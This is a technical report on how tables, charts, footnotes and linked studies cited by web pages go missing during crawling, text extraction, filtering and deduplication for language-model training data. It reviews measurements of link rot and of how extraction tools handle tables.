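# Training language models on web text whose cited evidence is missing

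## How a page's evidence goes missing before a model reads it

Most of the text that large language models learn from comes from web pages. People who write these pages usually put some of their evidence in a table, chart, footnote or linked study, and refer to it with words like "as the table shows" or "click here for the data". When a page is turned into training text, the table or study is often lost, but the words referring to it remain.

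Missing evidence is support that a document cites but is absent from the text a model trains on. A pointer is the wording or link that sends a reader to that support, such as "click here", "as Table 3 shows", or a numbered citation.

A model trained on many pages whose cited evidence is missing may learn to refer to evidence it has never seen, and perhaps to make up citations. This is hard to test, and no known experiment has isolated the effect in a model trained at web scale. Part of the difficulty is that different causes can leave similar text. A page may make a confident claim without evidence because a table was lost in conversion to text, a link died years ago, or nobody ever ran the study.

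### From web page to model

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages. Most public training sets draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected pages since 2008. Nagel and Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, counted 2.74 billion pages in that month's crawl. For each page, the archive stores the HTML, the marked-up text from which a browser builds the display. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in the mailing-list thread *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* (2019) that the archive leaves out images, videos and scripts because it serves people who want data to process, not pages to look at. According to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024), a successful capture is available as the complete response, as its metadata, and as a text-only version.

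Many developers do not publish what happens after that. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full pipeline for an open model. It began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. A program called Resiliparse first extracted plain text from the HTML. Filters then removed spam, non-English pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix. Web pages made up 76.1% of that mix and scientific PDFs 13.6%, with code, mathematics and Wikipedia supplying the rest.

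Imagine a health site with a short article on evening walks, made up of a headline, four sentences, a table of results by age group, a chart and a link to the study. Suppose the pipeline uses Resiliparse with its standard settings. A small example in Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation shows that the program keeps the visible text and each image's alternative text, which is the description an author supplies for people who cannot see the picture, but drops the addresses behind links. Suppose the pipeline also borrows a filter from C4, an influential web dataset of 2019. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that C4's builders kept only lines that end in a terminal punctuation mark and removed short lines.

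| Part of the page | What a reader sees | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Evening walks and blood pressure" | Nothing; the line has no closing punctuation |
| First sentence | "A short walk after dinner can lower blood pressure." | The same sentence |
| Second sentence | "As Table 1 shows, the drop was largest in people over 60." | The same sentence |
| Table 1 | Three age groups, with drops of 2, 4 and 7 points | Nothing; the rows do not end in punctuation |
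| Third sentence | "The chart below shows that most of the benefit came in the first month." | The same sentence |
| Chart | A line that falls steeply for four weeks and then flattens | Nothing; the crawler saved no image, and the filter removed the alternative text "Blood pressure by week" |
| Fourth sentence | "You can read the full study here.", with a link on the last word | The same sentence, with no link |

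The remaining text reads like finished prose, but three of its four sentences refer to something missing. This page is a bad case rather than a typical one, because a pipeline without the punctuation rule might have kept the table. The chart and the study would have been missing either way.

The surviving text then becomes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. When the model gets "As Table 1 shows, the drop was largest in people over", the adjustment raises the probability of "60", even if the table is missing from the earlier text and the model had nothing to work the answer out from.

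Olmo 3's larger model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in this way, then on a smaller amount of selected text, and then went through a stage that taught it to handle long documents. Post-training followed, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues used example answers for the model to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score higher. Before post-training began, the model had already learned whatever it would from pages like the one on evening walks.

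### The kinds of missing evidence

Evidence can be missing even when nothing has gone wrong. The crawler saves each address as a separate document, and the walking study has its own address, so the study was never part of the article. The same is true of any evidence a writer links to.

A linked page can also disappear or change after somebody has cited it. Link rot means that the address no longer leads to the cited page. Content drift means that the address still works but the page has changed. For example, if the health writer links to a guideline on blood pressure and the agency that publishes it later revises the thresholds, the link then leads to different numbers. Readers are less likely to notice drift than a dead link, because a plausible page still loads.

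Some content that appears on a page never reaches the crawler. Browsers run a page's scripts but crawlers commonly do not, so crawlers often miss whatever a script creates or requests, as *Google and JavaScript* (2014) explained. The limitation remains. In the mailing-list thread *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025), Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl described paywalls that stop working if a visitor does not run scripts, and added that the crawler would not detect them. If the chart on the example page were interactive, the HTML might hold only an empty box and a script to fill it. Some pages include a notice for visitors whose browsers cannot run scripts, which would show that something is missing, but Resiliparse skips such notices unless the user asks for them.

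Login requirements also keep evidence out of a crawl. Lindahl wrote that the crawler never sends cookies or tries to log in, and Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to accusations in *The Atlantic*, repeats that it does not go behind paywalls. A study that only subscribers can open will therefore normally be absent. Paywalls that rely on scripts are an exception. Because the crawler does not run scripts, it can miss a chart, but it may also save an article that an ordinary visitor cannot read.

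Crawlers also limit how much they download from each address. Common Crawl does so because some addresses serve endless streams, such as internet radio, according to its *Content is truncated*. In March 2025 it raised the limit from 1 MiB, a little over a million bytes, to 5 MiB. Nagel and Vaughan found that between the last crawl under the old limit and the first under the new one, the share of HTML pages cut short by the limit fell from 2.2% to 0.04%, and the share of PDFs fell from 25.7% to 6.8%.

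The old limit still matters because training sets include many years of crawls. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data and in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 24-trillion-token dataset from the company Essential AI, date from 2024 or earlier, so Common Crawl collected all of them while the 1 MiB limit was in force. A long HTML page that hits the limit loses its end, where reference lists and appendices tend to be. Truncation usually does more damage to a PDF, because the format keeps the index to the file's contents at the end, and much software cannot open the document without it. Ettinger and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they collected their scientific PDFs with their own crawler.

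Text extraction and the filters after it remove tables, figures and reference lists that were in the original HTML or PDF. On the example page, the table survived extraction but was removed by the filter. Removing duplicates can also delete evidence, though less obviously. Besides dropping whole copies, Ettinger and colleagues deleted repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more across the collection, keeping at least one copy of each. Deleting these stretches removed 14% of the text. They were targeting boilerplate such as headers and footers, but the rule as they describe it doesn't distinguish boilerplate from a table reprinted by a dozen news sites. Such a table could remain in one article and be deleted from the other eleven, while every sentence about it stays in place. This is an inference from the procedure, and the team did not report observing it.

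Documents can also be cut just before training. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, 8,192 tokens in Olmo 3's main stage, and the usual way to fill them is to join documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. A cut inside a document can put a table in one sequence and the discussion of it in the next. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) reports that this fragmentation makes models more prone to hallucination, meaning statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by what it was given. The paper proposes best-fit packing, which arranges whole documents in the sequences so that as few as possible are cut. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method in a recent model, again at 8,192 tokens. Documents longer than the sequence must still be cut, and long documents are common in science. Ettinger and colleagues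 counted more than 22.3 million PDFs of over 8,000 tokens in their collection.

Finally, there may never have been any evidence. A writer can promise a table and forget to paste it in, cite a paper that doesn't exist, or credit a claim to research that nobody carried out. Better crawling and extraction would recover much of the other missing material, but they can't help in these cases.

### Absent from the document, absent from the training set

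A text-only model does not follow links while it trains. Pretraining runs on a fixed body of text, although an assistant with a search tool may open web pages later, when somebody uses it. Once the link addresses are removed from the text, the word "here" becomes the same token whether it linked to a live study or a dead address. Keeping the addresses would not help much, because nothing in the characters of an address shows whether it still works.

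Link rot removes nothing from the citing document, because the linked study was never part of it. A dead link can affect only whether the study appears elsewhere in the training data as a separate document, and the link's current state is only a rough guide to that. The crawler may have saved the study in 2012, years before its address failed, and a training set built from a hundred old crawls could well include it.

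Even a study with a working link may never have entered the training data. Common Crawl does not visit sites that block its crawler, and it stops crawling publishers who send legal letters, as Lindahl told a user in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025). It generally takes a random selection of pages from the sites it does visit, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Archived pages must then pass through filters. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed scientific PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Long runs of numbers are poor training text for a language model, but a rule like this is also likely to remove data supplements, which contain the measurements behind a paper.

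When a cited page's content drifts, the training set could in principle still contain the version that the author cited, if the crawler saved the page both before and after the revision. But Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recent document from each group of near-copies. If the revision is small, such as one changed threshold in a long guideline, the two versions may well count as near-copies, and the cited version would then be removed.

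Even a study that did make it into the training set is not within the model's view when it is needed. At the moment of predicting "60", the model has only the current sequence to go on. The study, if it is anywhere, went by in some other sequence, perhaps weeks earlier, with nothing to tie it to the article on evening walks. So there are three quite different positions the model can be in:

- The table is in the same sequence, and the model can read the answer off.
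- The table is missing but the study is elsewhere in the training set, and the model may be able to recall the result.
- Neither is anywhere in the data, and the model can only guess from what such articles usually contain.

The model trains on the same sentence in all three positions. If missing evidence teaches models to bluff, it must do so mainly in the third position, and perhaps in the second when the model has seen the study too rarely to remember it. Counts of dead links or of pages with a lost table are not enough to show how often either case occurs.

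Dataset builders have started to label pages with missing content. Essential AI trained a small model to tag all 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*, and one of its categories is missing content. The tags in this category cover mentions of content that is not in the text ("Click Here References"), missing images or figures, missing referenced data (such as "See Table 3" with no table), truncated snippets, and text that no longer flows because key context is gone. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) is coarser and grades each document's completeness and technical quality on a four-step scale. Both systems use only the extracted text, so they can flag a document that says "click here" without a link, but they cannot tell whether the linked page was available, taken down, access-restricted or never existed.

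### Hard cases

A document might contain the sentence "Table 3 shows a 20% fall" but have lost the table. It is then missing evidence, because the 20% is the claim and the table was its support. Without the table, a reader can't tell what level the fall started from or how many people it concerned. If the prose also gives the counts, say 50 cases before and 40 after, the reader can work out the percentage, and the lost table mostly repeated the text. Essential AI's tag for missing referenced data would presumably fit both versions, which is a reason not to treat the number of tagged documents as the number of unsupported claims.

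Removing the footnotes from an encyclopedia article removes the sign that its claims had evidence. The evidence itself is in the books and papers the footnotes name, and was never in the article. Dataset builders often remove footnotes on purpose. The *wikipedia-markdown* dataset leaves out reference sections and citations "to reduce noise", and *FineWiki*, a Wikipedia dataset in 325 languages, excludes most reference sections. *Markdownified Datasets*, from the open model project Marin, also drops the bibliographies and footnotes of research papers.

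Thorough cleaning leaves only plain assertions, which don't teach a model to cite things that are not there, though they might teach it to state facts without citing anything. Careless cleaning can teach a model to cite missing things, because it may delete the reference list but leave a superscript 14 at the end of a sentence. Dataset builders who want to keep Wikipedia's footnotes attached to its claims can use Wikimedia Enterprise's structured dataset, which added parsed references in May 2026.

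Whether a model gets the evidence in an image depends on the alternative text the author wrote and whether the extraction tool keeps it. "Average pressure falls from 142 to 135 by week four, then levels off" gives a model most of the chart's evidence, while "Blood pressure by week" gives it none. Resiliparse keeps these descriptions by default, but NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, which wraps Resiliparse for preparing training data, leaves them out by default. When Resiliparse keeps a description, it prints it as an ordinary line of text. In its own worked example, the words "Some image" appear between a paragraph and a footer with no sign that there was a picture. A document can therefore end up with a stray phrase in place of a chart if the description is vague, or with the chart's evidence but no indication of where it came from if the description is good.

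The last case is the phrase "studies show", with no study named. On many web pages those words are a link to a study, and the extractor keeps the words but discards the address. On other pages the author never identified a study, so there is no particular document that a better pipeline could have kept. The studies may exist all the same, so it would be wrong to class the phrase as evidence that never existed. Both kinds of page produce the same training text, and only the original HTML can distinguish them. Anyone who wants to measure how much evidence web text really lacks therefore has to go back to the pages as the crawler saved them.

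## How often cited web pages disappear

Researchers who study lost web pages usually start with a list of addresses and have a program visit each one. This shows how quickly cited pages disappear, but not what a training set contains.

### Dead pages and dead links

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), from the Pew Research Center, is the study closest to training data because it sampled pages from Common Crawl. Pew took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all, and tried to open them in October and November 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those crawled in 2013 and 8% of those crawled earlier in 2023. Most of the missing pages were on sites that still worked, but for 9% of the sample the whole domain had stopped working.

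Most of those pages were probably never cited as evidence. Chapekis and colleagues also followed links from Wikipedia, news sites and US government sites to see whether cited pages still existed. A team at Harvard Law School did the same for *New York Times* articles from 1996 to mid-2019, testing deep links, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's home page. John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain reported the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*.

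| Where the links were | Links tested | Links dead | Pages with at least one dead link |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | All outside links in the references of 50,000 articles | 11% | 54% |
| News sites | Half the outside links on 500,000 pages | 5% | 23% |
| US government sites | A tenth of all links on 500,000 pages | 6% | 21% |
| *New York Times* | All deep links to other sites | 25% | 53% of articles with deep links |

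The last column probably understates the shares for news and government pages. The Pew team tested only a sample of the links on each page, so it counted a page as sound if its only dead link fell outside the sample. The Wikipedia figure of 54% may be too high, because the detailed results suggest that it describes only articles with at least one reference link, which make up 82% of the total. If so, the share of all articles is nearer 45%.

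The largest sample gave the highest rate of loss. For *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) took 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between 1996 and 2021 in the Wayback Machine, its public collection of saved pages. When they revisited the addresses in 2023, only 35.3% still led to a working page. Among the addresses that had stopped working, the median lifespan was 2.3 years, with a median of 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 for deep links. These figures are not life expectancies for web pages in general, because they exclude addresses that still worked.

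### References in scholarly papers

Researchers have measured link rot and content drift separately and at scale only for links in scholarly papers. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) collected more than 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012, and extracted over a million references to ordinary web pages such as project sites, blogs and software. It excluded links to other journal articles, which have their own permanent identifiers and archives.

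*Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) reports link rot rates for 2012 publications of 13% on the preprint server arXiv, 14% in PubMed Central and 22% at the publisher Elsevier. For 2005 publications, the rates were 18%, 36% and 41%, respectively.

The study is better known for finding that one in five articles suffers from "reference rot", or seven in ten of those that cite web pages. An article counts if even one of its references is dead, or if no web archive saved the cited page within 14 days of the article's publication. A page that still works and has never changed can therefore count as rotten. Most of the headline figure must come from missing snapshots rather than dead pages, since about 75% of references had no snapshot from that period.

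Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, used the same references to measure drift directly. To know what each page looked like when it was cited, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the citing article came out and the first one after. They kept a reference only if the two snapshots scored as identical on four measures of text similarity, which left 313,591 references, about 30% of the total. When they tried to open the live pages in August 2015, 21% were gone. Of the pages they could compare, 76% had changed.

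That 76% counts even small changes in the text. Under a looser cutoff, which treats a page as stable if its average similarity is above 80 out of 100, between 60% and 70% of the pages cited in 2012 had stayed stable. Many changes would also not harm the citing paper. For example, the most cited address in the collection, with 6,697 references, is the home page of the statistics software R. A paper that cites this page to identify the software used is not harmed when the news on the page changes.

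For evidence, whether a page still has the cited information matters more than whether its link works. The Harvard team's reviewers opened 4,500 of the *Times* links that still worked and judged whether each page had the information the article had referred to. According to CJR, 13% did not, with the rate rising from 4% for 2019 articles to 25% for 2009 articles. Including dead links, roughly 35% of the newspaper's deep links no longer led to what the reporter had cited.

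Rates in other scholarly collections are similar. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2017 study of doctoral theses by Massicotte and Botter, who found that 23% of references were dead and about half had drifted from their original content. Links to data and methods, which are often the evidence, seem to break somewhat less often. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) reports problems with about 15% of such links from 2011 and under 5% of those from 2021.

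### Why the rates differ

The rates differ partly because some count dead links and others count pages with at least one dead link. In Pew's sample of Wikipedia articles, 11% of reference links were dead, and 54% of articles had at least one dead reference link. If 11% of links die at random, a page with four links has a 37% chance of containing at least one dead link, and a page with twenty has a 90% chance. The typical article in the sample has four reference links, but the average is about twenty because a few articles have very many.

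Age explains much of the rest. In the *Times*, 6% of links from 2018 were dead, compared with 43% of links from 2008 and 72% from 1998. The average for a whole archive therefore depends heavily on how many of its articles are old.

Garg and colleagues at Old Dominion found that about 60% of addresses first saved between 2012 and 2021 were dead, while Chapekis and colleagues at Pew found rates of 22% to 38% for pages crawled between 2013 and 2021. The two teams defined "dead" differently. The Pew team counted a page as dead only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes. It counted timeouts as alive, along with "soft 404s", pages that display a "not found" message while the server returns a success code. The Old Dominion team counted every address that did not end in a success code as dead, including timeouts and the refusals that some sites send to automated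 visitors.

The samples differ too. Pew's contained only pages that had worked when Common Crawl collected them. For 11% of the Old Dominion addresses, the Wayback Machine held no capture with the standard HTTP success code, so some may never have led to a page. In *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) say they also reduced the number of addresses from the most popular domains and from domains with only one address. They doubt that an unbiased sample of the web exists.

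Cited pages also seem to last longer than ordinary ones. McCown, Chan and colleagues checked 4,387 cited addresses in 2004 and 2005 and estimated a half-life of about ten years (*The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*). The *Times* figures imply roughly eleven to fifteen years. By contrast, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) put the half-life of addresses on German university sites at 2.2 years (*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*). Cited pages may last longer because writers choose stable sources. The crawl-based half-life may also look too short, because a page can drop out of a crawler's reach while it still works.

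### What a dead link means for training data

These rates all reflect whether links worked on the day somebody tested them, not on the day a crawler saved the page. Pew found that 38% of pages from 2013 had vanished by 2023, but it took those pages from Common Crawl, so a crawler had already saved them all. Readers can no longer open the vanished pages, but a model may well have trained on their text. The 38% therefore counts pages that were available for training, which is nearly the opposite of counting evidence missing from training data.

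Crawls also miss many working pages, and link rot further lowers the chance that a later crawl will include a given page. Paris and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate this from 15 crawls of the same university sites between 2013 and 2021. They found that the overlap between two crawls shrank by about 27% for each year between them. Projecting back to a gap of zero, they estimated that two crawls made at the same moment would share 46% of their addresses. If each crawl is a random draw, 46% is also the share of available pages that one crawl captures. The chance that a crawl *t* years later includes a given page is then

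$$f(t) = 0.46 \times 0.73^t$$

which is 46% at the start and 18% after three years. Real crawls are not random draws, and pages on university sites may not behave like news or health pages.

Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *MegaWika 2*. They collected the web citations from Wikipedia articles in 50 languages and found 87 million distinct addresses. Only 1.4 million of these, or 1.6%, also appeared in FineWeb-Edu, a training set of web pages filtered for educational value. The real overlap must be larger, because they compared the addresses exactly as written, and a page listed under "http" in one place and "https" in the other did not match. Even so, the great majority of what Wikipedia cites seems to be absent from FineWeb-Edu, and dead links can explain only a small part of that absence.

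They also tried to download the cited pages and got usable text for about a quarter of the addresses, although Pew found only 11% of English Wikipedia's reference links dead. Their download program timed out after ten seconds, skipped very large pages, and ran into paywalls and tests to keep out bots.

Link rot also makes claims harder to check, but web archives preserve some of the lost pages. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Sawood Alam looked up all 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine. Of these addresses, 16% were dead but had a saved copy, and about 10% were dead with no saved copy, for a total of 26% dead. (The post's opening summary gives the rescue rate as 15% of dead pages, but the figures in its table make it about 60%.) The Archive had saved only 38% of the dead pages from 2013. Its near-perfect record for the last few years is partly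 circular, because it now takes in Common Crawl's own captures.

A saved copy may also come from the wrong date. Jones and colleagues could confirm for only 30% of references that a snapshot matched what the author had cited. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) reports that publishers including *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* now limit or block the Wayback Machine, largely out of concern that AI companies use it, so archive coverage of news may get worse. An archived copy helps a person who looks for it, but it doesn't help a model unless someone adds it to the training data.

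### From a rot rate to unsupported claims

Suppose a training set built from a single crawl contains 1,000 claims, each supported only by one linked page. Estimating how many have lost their support takes more steps than applying Wikipedia's 11% rate of missing cited pages, which would give 110.

| Assumption | Share | Basis | Claims whose cited page remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linked page exists when the crawler runs | 89% | Pew's rate for Wikipedia references | 890 |
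| The crawler saves it | 46% | The estimate for German university sites | 409 |
| The filters keep it | 25% | A guess; Olmo 3's first filters kept about 15% of all documents, and cited pages are probably better than average | 102 |

That leaves 898 claims without their cited page. Some will have support elsewhere in the training set, perhaps in a news story about the same study. If that is true of half of them, another guess, about 449 claims have no support anywhere. With *N* claims, a rot rate *r*, a crawl coverage *c*, a share *k* that survives filtering and a share *o* with other support, the estimate is

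$$U = N \times \left(1 - (1 - r) \times c \times k\right) \times (1 - o)$$

The estimate changes little with the rate of link rot. It falls from 449 to about 443 with no link rot and rises to 464 with a rate of 38%. Replacing the first three steps with the 1.6% overlap from Barham and colleagues gives 492.

The formula also assumes that no page drifted before the crawler reached it and that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. An obscure page is more likely to disappear, the crawler is more likely to miss it, and its findings are less likely to be repeated elsewhere, so the unsupported claims will cluster around obscure sources. Link rot matters even less in a training set that combines many old crawls.

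The share of claims with other support affects the estimate far more. If it is nine-tenths instead of half, the estimate drops from 449 to 90. This share can't be measured by testing links. It would require taking a sample of claims and searching the training set for evidence for each one.

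## How often tables and figures are lost from training text

Unlike evidence lost to link rot, tables and charts are on the citing page itself. The crawler has usually saved the tables, so whether they reach the training text depends mostly on the extraction tool and the filters applied after it. The best evidence on how often tables and charts are lost comes from comparisons of extraction tools and from one very large dataset with a label for this fault.

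### How extraction tools choose what to keep

HTML does not reliably mark where an article begins and ends, so extraction tools use rules of thumb to separate it from the menus, adverts and footers around it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, three free tools that large open datasets use.

jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one as content or boilerplate. It considers how long the block is, how much of it consists of links, and how many stopwords it contains, meaning very common words such as "the" and "of". Ordinary sentences are full of stopwords and rows of figures have almost none, so this test favours prose over tables. The builders of Nemotron-CC, a dataset from NVIDIA, chose jusText because it left them with more tokens after quality filtering than Trafilatura did.

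Trafilatura also works by rules, but it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs. It can fall back on jusText when its own rules fail. The FineWeb datasets use Trafilatura. Resiliparse applies simpler rules based on HTML tags and text patterns, and its main advantage is speed. Olmo 3 and Essential-Web both use it. Some older datasets, including C4, use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies instead of choosing an extractor.

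Li and colleagues ran the tools on pages with data tables and printed four examples.

| Page | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund data | Keeps both tables | Keeps both tables | Removes both |
| Article in a medical journal | Keeps the table, but puts entries on separate lines | Keeps the table | Removes it |
| Soccer statistics | Keeps both tables | Keeps both tables | Removes both |
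| Pokémon moves | Keeps the rows, but runs some cells together | Loses most of the contents | Removes the tables |

The Pokémon page has a table of the moves that a creature called Whiscash can learn, and the two tools damaged it in different ways. Trafilatura dropped the table but kept the notes beneath it, including one that explains what bold type in the table means. Resiliparse kept the table but turned a move's power of 80 and accuracy of 90% into "08080 09090%". The evidence is still there, but a model could easily learn the wrong number from it. Both tools also kept an instruction to click on some numbers at the top of the page.

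On the imaginary page about evening walks, jusText would probably delete Table 1 but keep the sentence beginning "As Table 1 shows". The same rule causes both results, because it removes text with few stopwords, and the table has hardly any while the sentence has plenty.

### Why developers may not notice

Extraction also affects which pages get into a training set, because quality filters score the extracted text. Li and colleagues extracted the same Common Crawl pages with each of the three tools, then applied identical filtering and deduplication to the results. Of all the pages that survived at least once, 61% survived with only one tool. For about a quarter of web domains with enough pages to compare, a single tool accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages.

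These losses barely affect scores on standard benchmarks. Small models trained on the Resiliparse and Trafilatura versions averaged 28.3 and 28.6 on a broad set of language tasks, a difference well within the variation between runs. A developer who picks a tool by its benchmark scores could therefore unknowingly choose one that deletes tables.

The team had to build a special experiment to see the difference. They selected pages likely to contain real data tables, requiring header cells, regular rows and a minimum size. They then used a classifier to favour tables like those on Wikipedia and government sites over product lists and forum indexes. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of 80% general web text and 20% table pages, changing only the tool that extracted the table pages. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables supplied from Wikipedia.

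| Table pages in the training mix | Score on table questions (%) |
|---|---|
| None, with twice as much training | 1.1 |
| Extracted with jusText | 1.6 |
| Extracted with Trafilatura | 3.7 |
| Extracted with Resiliparse | 11.9 |

These are low scores from small training runs. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which trained on far more text, scored 29.3. But the effect also held for a more thoroughly trained model. The team replaced the last stage of that model's training with a mix that included Resiliparse's table pages, then blended the result with the original model. Its score rose from 5.0 to 22.4, with little loss on other tests.

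It isn't clear why Trafilatura did so much worse than Resiliparse. Formatting alone is an unlikely explanation, because the model trained on Resiliparse's output did better even when the test presented tables in markdown, which Trafilatura uses. Li and colleagues could not rule out that Trafilatura had lost some table cells or handled the surrounding text differently.

The jusText model is the most relevant here because about 28 billion of its 138 billion training tokens came from pages that had contained data tables before jusText removed most of them. Unsurprisingly, the model learned almost nothing about reading tables. The team did not test whether it also became more likely to refer to tables it had not seen, and WikiTableQuestions cannot measure this because it always supplies the table.

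Programming tutorials gave a similar result. jusText often drops blocks of code, leaving explanations without their examples. When Li and colleagues added tutorials to the last stage of a model's training, the model scored 25.0 on a code-writing test if Resiliparse had extracted the text and 21.4 if jusText had. It scored 22.5 with general web text instead of tutorials. Tutorials that are missing code may therefore be slightly worse than no tutorials, but a one-point gap between single training runs is weak evidence.

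### How much of a table survives

Four sample pages are too few to give a loss rate. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) compares Trafilatura with a system also called PACE on 25 pages from five sites that have many tables. The PACE system, from the company ProRata.ai, uses a language model to study a few pages from one publisher and work out extraction rules for that site. Liu and Srikanth scored both tools by F1, which combines the share of extracted cells that are correct with the share of original cells recovered. A perfect extraction scores 1.

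| Site | Trafilatura | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball Reference standings | 0.625 | 0.945 |
| Wikipedia lists | 0.523 | 0.900 |
| US employment releases | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| W3Schools programming reference | 0.180 | 1.000 |
| StockAnalysis financial pages | 0.000 | 0.919 |

The employment releases are the most relevant to missing evidence because they are largely commentary on their own tables. Trafilatura is much better with prose, and recovered 98% of the text of news articles from 16 publishers.

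The table scores probably overstate the loss. A cell counts as correct only if it is in the right column, so a table that has shifted by one column can score near zero even if every number is intact. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference versions of the tables and helped to produce PACE's rules, which may favour PACE. The paper also has an arithmetic problem, because it gives Trafilatura an overall table score of 0.461 but the five site scores average 0.354. On either figure, "about half" fairly summarises what Trafilatura recovers from pages like these, and the range across sites is more informative than the average.

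Liu and Srikanth also checked whether each tool kept the addresses of images inside the article. Trafilatura scored 0.318 and PACE 0.516. A text-only model would not see the images in either case, but a dataset builder would need the addresses to add them back later.

### Tables and figures in PDFs

Scientific papers often use phrases like "as Table 3 shows", and many papers reach training sets as PDFs. A PDF mainly records where characters go on a page, so software usually has to infer that a group of numbers is a table.

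GROBID, a free program used to build several of the largest open collections of papers, reads the characters from a paper's file and uses a series of small models to label them as paragraph, heading, table and so on. In *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID*, Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta (2026) tested how well GROBID finds tables in four collections of documents. Its F1 score was 0.666 on the easiest collection, 0.430 on another and about 0.16 on the other two. When GROBID misses a table, the contents can end up in the neighbouring paragraphs as a run of numbers without rows or columns.

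The team added an image-recognition model that draws boxes around figures and tables. GROBID then sends everything inside the boxes to separate models for figures and tables, instead of to the model that assembles the body text. With this change, the score for finding tables rose to between 0.926 and 0.975 on all four collections. In 2,595 materials science papers, the share of body-text paragraphs recovered also rose from 83% to 92%.

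Foppiano and colleagues then tested the two steps separately. Removing the figures and tables from the text produced the entire improvement in the body text. Sending them to the other models changed the similarity between the extracted and original text by at most 0.0003, but this step is still essential because the figures and tables would be lost without it.

The body-text score cannot detect that loss, because the reference text excludes figures and tables. A developer who wanted clean prose for training and used this score to measure success could delete every table in a collection of papers, leave in all the sentences that refer to those tables, and see the score go up.

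Finding a table is also easier than reproducing it. The improved system scored between 0.58 and 0.72 on a measure of how closely the structure and cell contents match the original, where 1 is perfect. GROBID's table model had been trained on only 75 examples from 22 documents. The image-recognition step makes processing nearly five times as expensive, at roughly $1,000 to $1,350 per million papers. Systems that read each page as an image cost even more because they need graphics processors. Docling, the cheapest of these in the comparison, cost more than $3,000 per million papers.

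### A label for missing content

*Essential-Web v1.0* comes closest to a direct count. It labels each of its 23.6 billion documents for missing content, with separate values for lost figures, lost data and "click here" references. Each document gets one main label and can have a second, so the labels record at most two of the three problems on a page with a lost table, a lost chart and a "click here" that no longer links to anything.

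Neither Essential AI's *Essential-Web* paper nor the dataset card reports how many documents received each label value. The labels are public, so anyone able to scan the dataset could count them, but the count would be easy to misread because the labels are not very reliable.

Essential AI measured reliability with a variant of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects the agreement between two labellers for the agreement they would reach by chance. If two labellers agree on a share $P_o$ of documents and chance alone would produce a share $P_e$, then

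$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Essential AI's version is lenient, since two labellers who each give two labels count as agreeing if they share at least one.

A model with half a billion parameters labelled the full dataset after being trained to imitate the labels of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On 2,017 random documents, the large model's labels for missing content had an average kappa of 0.66 with those of two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small model's average kappa was 0.48 overall and 0.57 on scientific and technical documents.

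Much of this drop seems to come from a shortcut that saved computing time. In a trial reported in *Essential-Web v1.0*, a model of the same small size scored 0.64 when it read the full labelling instructions with every document and wrote out its answers at length. A version that saw no instructions and answered in short codes scored 0.50. Essential AI used the second format because it was about 14 times as fast. The two formats performed about equally well on average across all the categories in the trial, so the choice was reasonable for the dataset as a whole, even though it was bad for this label.

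In this work, nobody checked the missing-content label against human judgement. Six people annotated 1,150 documents for Essential AI, but only for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level.

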